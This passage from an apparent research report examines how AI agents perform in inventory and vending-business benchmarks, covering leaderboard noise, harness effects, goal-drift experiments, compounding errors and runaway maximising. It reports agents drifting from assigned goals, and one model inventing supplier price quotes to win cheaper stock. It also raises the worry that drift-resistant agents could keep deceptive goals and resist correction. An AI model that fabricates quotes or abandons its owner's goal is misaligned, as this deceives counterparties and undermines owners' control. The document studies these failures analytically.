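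| AutoVend: GPT-6.1 Sol above the fixed rules | 3 | 98,000 yuan | 20,000 yuan | Yes |

In the September top ten, GPT-6 Astra was the only model with a clear lead over the one directly below it. If the plus-or-minus figures are standard errors, even that lead is less than twice its standard error. The leaderboard can separate strong models from weak ones, but most of the positions near the top could be due to chance.

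Differences among the newer results may also be due to chance. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Astra by $970, but if Gemini's runs vary as much as Astra's, the standard error of that gap is about $680. Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5 on average, but the standard error for Opus 5 alone is $936, so the apparent decline between the two Claude models may not be real.

Results from the competitive Arena are even less certain, because each report covers so few games. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. If three equally good players played four games, one of them would win at least three about a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol's large lead when each model played alone is better evidence that it is the strongest of the three.

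A small number of runs is even less informative about rare disasters. A model that went bankrupt in 45% of its simulated years would have a 5% chance of surviving five in a row, so five successful runs don't rule out a failure rate that high. Thirty successful runs would rule out failure rates above about 10%. A firm mainly concerned with the worst case therefore needs many more runs than one only comparing averages.

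### The software around the model

Every score depends on both the model and its harness. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that they use one simple harness for every model to avoid favoring any of them, but acknowledged that their prompt might still happen to suit some models better. A host added that a harness tailored to one model may not suit its next version.

Testing every model with the same harness shows which one performs best with that harness, but a firm can adapt the software to the model it buys. Tuning the harness separately for each model would come closer to the performance the firm will get, but the founders pointed out that nobody knows when the tuning is finished. Letting models build their own tools isn't a solution yet either. When Andon Labs tried this in a similar business, the models tended to build needlessly complex inventory systems.

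Changing the test setup can alter the gaps between models without changing their ranking. In experiments by Long and colleagues, the four main models finished in the same order with the standard prompt, a budget cap, shared demand figures and a reworded goal. But GPT-4o mini's costs were nearly ten times Qwen's with the standard prompt, and only about six times with a budget cap.

Whether a model beats people can depend entirely on the information the harness gives it. In the beer game, GPT-4o mini's costs were more than double the students' average with the standard prompt, but 32% below it when the model was given the demand history and volatility analysis. A claim that this model plays better or worse than people therefore means little without a description of what it was shown.

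Instructions can also hide a weakness. The prompt in Anthropic's office shop set a limit on orders, so the agent's sensible order sizes are weak evidence that it would show restraint without one. Removing the limit would have tested this better, but it would have cost more.

The most useful way to find the cause of an agent's errors is to add one aid at a time. If a running list of stock and orders removes the errors, the agent was probably losing track of them. If a calculator removes the errors, the agent was getting the arithmetic wrong. If neither helps, the more likely problem is that the agent isn't choosing the right calculation, or does it but doesn't use the result.

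### Old models in recent papers

A recent paper can report results from older models. Liu and colleagues published their newsvendor results in December 2025, but the models they tested included GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-4o, released in 2024. Chen and colleagues' broader study of 18 human biases used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These papers are good evidence that some language models order badly when the prompt looks like a human experiment, but poor evidence about the agents a firm would use now.

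Liu and colleagues' experiment would be easy to repeat because their code is public and ten repetitions of 15 rounds at each of the two costs take only 300 decisions for each type of demand. Fish and colleagues have updated their own results by repeating their pricing experiment with GPT-5.2.

Memorization becomes a problem again with newer models, however. GPT-4 could not have been trained on a paper about its own newsvendor orders, but the training data for a 2026 model may include both that paper and the human study behind it. A repeat with current models should therefore include a disguised version of the problem. Otherwise, any improvement might only reflect descriptions of the mistake in the training data.

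## What the failures show about pursuing a goal over a long time

An agent that orders 16 cases as the retailer when 8 would do may have the wrong goal, or it may be pursuing the right goal badly. The difference matters to anyone who plans to leave the agent unsupervised for months, because a better stock record can help if the agent has lost track of its inventory but not if it has the wrong goal.

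An agent may consistently pursue the wrong goal, like a shop agent that tries never to run out of stock when its owner wants profit. Its goal may vary between runs, so that a wholesaler keeps down its own costs in one game and the whole chain's in the next. It may have the right goal but lose track of the situation, like a retailer that reorders 20 cases already on the way. Or it may pursue the stated goal by means its owner would reject, such as inventing a price quote to get cheaper soda. A transcript can expose an invented quote, but an order for 16 cases could result from any of the other three faults.

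### What orders reveal about a goal

The newsvendor problem shows how little can follow from orders alone. Suppose a buyer privately counts each missed sale as costing an extra s francs and each leftover unit as costing an extra t francs. With a price of 12 and a unit cost of c, this buyer's best order meets all demand with probability

(12 − c + s)/(12 + s + t)

Students in Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment ordered an average of 177 units when each unit cost 3 and 134 when each cost 9. A buyer who calculated perfectly would order about the same amounts if they also counted a penalty of about 16 for each unit of unmet demand (s) and about 14 for each unsold unit (t). The averages are therefore equally consistent with a buyer who wants only profit but adjusts too little to the cost, and with one who calculates perfectly but also wants to avoid shortages and leftovers.

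Multiplying the price and costs by ten would help separate the two explanations. If the private dislikes stayed at 16 and 14 francs, they would matter much less, and the orders would move to about 212 and 91. A buyer who anchors on average demand would have no reason to change either order.

For GPT-4's orders of 182 and 175, the same calculation gives private costs of roughly 150 francs per missed sale and 100 per leftover unit, for a product that sells for 12. LLaMA-8B ordered more when units cost more, which no dislike of missed sales or leftover units can explain. It is much more likely that these models barely used the unit cost than that they had such a strange goal.

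In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) study how well agents keep to their goals. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat a system as if it had goals when doing so yields useful predictions, and they make no claim about what happens inside the model. By that standard, a goal attributed to an agent should predict what it will order when it faces new costs.

Asking an agent to state its goal is quicker but less dependable. When Arike and colleagues did this at the end of a run, the answers matched the agents' behaviour fairly well. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found a much weaker link between stated intentions and behaviour. Reasoning models mentioned exploring new options in 92% of their written reasoning, but how strongly they stated this intention did not correlate with two measures of how much they explored,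 and correlated only weakly with a third.

### Sterman's argument about delays and feedback

Sterman's explanation of the beer game is that people can have a sensible goal and still fail because the rule they follow ignores delays. Sterman compares hammering a nail with ordering dinner. Someone hammering a nail checks whether the head sticks out, hits it and checks again, which works because each blow takes effect at once. A hungry diner who followed the same rule would ignore the delay between ordering and being served, and would order another meal every time the waiter passed until the first one arrived.

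The fitted ordering rules suggest that players neglected goods on the way and also underestimated the delay. Sterman estimates that they wanted a supply line of about 8.4 cases, but a four-week delay requires 16 even at the old sales rate of 4 cases a week. The estimate is rough because players varied widely. They also seem to have kept the opening stock of 12 cases as their target, although nothing in the game's rules recommended it.

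Sterman had seen similar mistakes in an earlier one-person game, so distrust of other players cannot be the whole explanation. Players in that game made investment decisions in a simulated economy and produced large cycles, although nothing outside their control was cyclical. They too underestimated delays and overlooked decisions that had not yet taken effect.

This argument applies to some of the models' failures. Beer-game agents gave too little weight to goods on the way, and some Vending-Bench runs began to collapse when an agent misread a delivery date and blamed someone else. These errors are harder to explain in a model than in a player working against the clock, since the model's prompt can state the delay and the goods on order. Yet Long and colleagues found that giving agents their inventory position helped little. Sterman's players also had the figures on their record sheets,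 so both models and people may have trouble using this information even when they have it.

Misjudged delays are a weaker explanation for why identical games turn out differently, because they can enlarge a small difference between runs but not create one. They don't explain invented price quotes at all.

### Goal drift in simulated trading

Arike and colleagues designed a test in which an agent's purchases show which of two goals it is pursuing. The agent manages a share portfolio for a fictional firm. It is instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in, and each share suits only one of these goals. It then receives emails and news articles that push it toward the other goal without directly ordering it to change. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in shares that suit its assigned goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift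 score is 0.2.

All four models in the study, which date from 2024, drifted when they were simply told the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" and to ignore the other greatly reduced the drift. Some of the original drift may therefore have been deference, since a fund manager who hears complaints from investors has some reason to listen unless the owner has ruled that out.

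In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily as a step toward cutting emissions, then switch back to cutting them. This tests for intrinsification, the researchers' term for treating a means as a goal in its own right. Longer temporary phases produced more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with temporary phases of 64 quarters. Agents were more likely to keep old shares they should have sold than to buy new ones they shouldn't have. A shop agent with this weakness might stop ordering Christmas goods in January but fail to mark down the ones it had left.

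To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Most agents then drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main problem. When the researchers kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They infer that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense is also scored as drifting, even if it has not adopted another goal.

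Newer models did much better in the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all seven kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters apart from minor fluctuations. But when they took over a portfolio from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted from the goal, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. A firm that replaces its ordering agent and gives the new one the old conversation log could pass on the old agent's habits too.

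The drift score doesn't always indicate a changed goal. For example, an agent that holds only cash scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In some runs, models put all their new money into the right shares but failed to sell the old ones, which looks more like unfinished work than a new goal. Unclear instructions explain part of this. GPT-5 mini stopped making the error when told that its budget included the shares it already held, but this helped most other models only slightly or not at all.

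Menon and colleagues also replaced the profit goal in the instructions with the emissions goal after 15 quarters, without announcing the change. The GPT-5 and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet's reasoning version usually switched. The models that kept pursuing profit may have missed the new instruction, or may have given more weight to their own behaviour over the previous 15 quarters.

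*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which a temporary subgoal displaces the overall goal. This includes cases where an agent in a team puts its own role first. A wholesaler that cuts its own costs at the chain's expense would count only if it had been instructed to consider the whole chain, and some beer-game prompts don't include that instruction.

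### How small errors add up

A long task can fail without any drift, because every step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing t steps without an error is p^t. At 99% per step, that is about 37% over 100 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how long a task an agent can complete with probability s:

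number of steps = ln(s)/ln(p)

An agent that is 99% accurate on each step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task without error, and at 99.9% accuracy it has the same chance on a 693-step task. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test can therefore let an agent complete tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that a single uncorrected error ruins the task, but a shop can survive some errors. A simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 takes at least 3,000 messages. At 99.9% accuracy per message, only about 5% of runs would be free of errors, yet current models routinely get through the year. They must either be far more accurate than that or survive most of their mistakes.

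An agent that corrects its errors can stop them from accumulating. Suppose a correct stock record has a 1% chance of becoming wrong each day, and an agent with a wrong record has a 10% chance each day of noticing and fixing it. The chance that the record is wrong levels off at about 9%, so it is about the same on day 1,000 as on day 100. Without corrections, that chance reaches 63% by day 100.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a task much like keeping a stock ledger. The model received a list of words, each with a number. In each turn it saw one of the words and had to add that word's number to a running total. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

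Past mistakes made new ones more likely. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the history, later accuracy fell, even in larger models. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and removing the earlier history also helped the models that didn't reason. This resembles the inherited drift in the trading experiments, but no rival goal was present here, so a history of bad decisions can evidently lead to more of them by itself.

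The running total is also a task that ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet, does without errors. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Repeated runs make it possible to divide a model's errors into two parts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the standard formula

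error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the answers spread around that average. If the right order is 8 cases, three runs that order 14, 16 and 18 have a squared bias of 64 and a variance of about 2.7, so variance makes up 4% of the squared error. Three runs that order 2, 8 and 14 have no bias, so variance makes up all of their squared error.

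Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when comparing attempts at the same problem. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of variance stayed level or rose, though these results were noisy.

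They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But an agent can be biased without having a wrong goal. A retailer that overlooks the supply line in every run is biased towards ordering too much, even if it aims to minimise costs. Variance doesn't show that an agent's aim has changed either, since random arithmetic errors also make its orders vary.

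In the beer game, the share of error due to bias should be calculated from orders instead of costs. Bias accounts for 79% of the error in GPT-5 mini's costs over 25 weeks if the right answer is taken to be $528, the cost of simply passing orders on. But ordering too much and ordering too little both raise costs, so erratic orders raise the average cost and appear as bias even when they are right on average.

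Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers. Hägele and colleagues note that this is impractical for most actions in the world, because an agent usually can't return to the starting point and try again. A shop can average ten proposed orders before sending one, but it can't go back and repeat years of trading to average the results.

### Holding a target and maximising

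Profit rises with stock up to a point and then falls, so a shop owner who wants as much profit as possible needs to hold stock near a target. An agent that starts to treat more stock as always better is pursuing stock as a goal in itself instead of as a means to profit.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep a quantity near a target over 100 steps. It used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models from 2024. Random changes pushed the quantity away from its target, and the model could add to it or wait. The feedback penalised too much as well as too little. Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity, but when there were two independent quantities, they often pushed one far above its target.

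In one run, GPT-4o mini held both quantities close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps. It then kept adding to the second quantity when it should have waited, and finished 227 units above its target. In another run, it increased the amount it added from 15 units to 325, 5 at a time with a few interruptions, and ended 10,978 units above the target.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online account of the same research, argue that these models fall back on maximising a single quantity, rather than merely losing track, and usually don't recover. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the models imitate their own recent actions. The second run fits this explanation better, because an agent trying to get as much as possible would have no obvious reason to climb in steps of exactly 5, while a text predictor could easily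 continue the sequence 15, 20, 25. The published examples come without overall failure rates, so it is unclear how common either pattern was.

The next table shows how such failures would look in a retailer's orders. Customers normally buy 8 cases a week but buy only 2 in week 2. The first agent holds its inventory position at 32 cases, the second repeats its previous order, and the third orders 2 more each week. The table lists each agent's inventory position just before it orders.

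| Week | Customers buy | Holds a target: position / order | Repeats: position / order | Escalates: position / order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 24 / 8 | 24 / 8 | 24 / 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 / 2 | 30 / 8 | 30 / 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 / 8 | 30 / 8 | 32 / 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 24 / 8 | 30 / 8 | 36 / 14 |
| 5 | 8 | 24 / 8 | 30 / 8 | 42 / 16 |

The agent that repeats its order never gets rid of the 6 surplus cases. It is not maximising anything, but its stock will drift further from the target with every surprise in demand. In AutoVend, Kimi K3's repeated purchases of the same 21 products look more like this than like an attempt to build up endless stock.

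An experimenter can measure this by adding one case to the inventory position and seeing how much the order changes. An agent with a fixed target orders one case less. If this reduction shrinks toward zero during a run, the agent has stopped regulating its stock. If the reduction stays at one case but all the orders grow, the agent has raised its target, which may be sensible if sales have risen.

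Holding a quantity at a target also matters for safety. Pihlakas and colleagues point out that an agent with a target gains nothing by going past it, so it has less reason to take extreme measures. An agent that maximizes profit has no such limit and can always earn a little more, for example by cheating another supplier.

### Experiments that would separate the four cases

In an existing shop or beer-game simulation, a researcher could supply a perfect ledger of stock and orders, restate the original goal halfway through, or change the costs. The results of these changes would differ depending on the fault.

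| Fault | Perfect ledger | Goal restated | Costs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady aim at the wrong quantity | Same error | Little change, unless the agent had drifted | Orders fit the agent's own aim better than the new costs |
| Aim varies between runs | Runs still differ | Runs become more alike | Some runs respond correctly and others don't |
| Right aim, lost record | Error disappears | Same error | Orders move the right way but start from a wrong stock figure |
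| Means the owner would reject | Same conduct | Same conduct | More cheating where it pays more |

Each change needs a control. A reminder of the goal also interrupts the agent's routine, so other runs should receive an unrelated message of the same length. The ledger should not include a recommended order, because a recommendation could also help an agent that has the record but can't use it. Deleting the agent's own past messages while keeping the ledger would show whether the agent was copying its earlier behaviour.

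Showing beer-game agents their inventory position helped only a little, which suggests that losing track of it doesn't fully explain their failures. Gemini 3 Flash responded weakly to costs in InventoryBench. It may have been trying to avoid empty shelves regardless of cost, or it may not have been using the costs properly. GPT-4o's newsvendor orders became almost perfect when the prompt contained the formula, which would be unlikely if it had a settled preference for some other quantity. No single model has gone through all three tests, so these results can't be combined into one diagnosis.

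### Warning signs or bookkeeping errors

Some researchers see early signs of unsafe behaviour in these failures. Arike and colleagues worry that an agent that pursues money or power as a temporary step could adopt it as a permanent aim. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that the runaway quantities show language models are more like single-minded maximisers than many people assume. Menon and colleagues add that resistance to drift is also risky, because an agent that can keep a goal for months can also keep a deceptive one, and may be harder to correct.

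Others can point to how much ordinary tools help, such as software that calculates the orders or a simple budget cap. Sinha and colleagues argue that failures on long, simple tasks are often failures to carry out a plan, so they are weak evidence of how well a model can reason. On this view, a firm should give its agent a ledger and a calculator before worrying about the agent's goals.

The evidence better supports the bookkeeping explanation for the orders themselves, because newer models mostly keep to a stated goal under pressure and the most dramatic runaway behaviour comes from small, old models. But bookkeeping errors cannot explain the false quotes in Vending-Bench. Claude Opus 5.5 calculated its invented prices from the real ones, so it must have kept track of the real ones correctly.

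Better tools would not prevent this kind of conduct and could make it more effective. Hägele and colleagues raise a similar concern about training: as models become more capable, their random errors and their departures from the training objective may both shrink, leaving mistakes in the objective itself as the main source of harm. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt has such a mistake, since it rewards profit and leaves out honesty.
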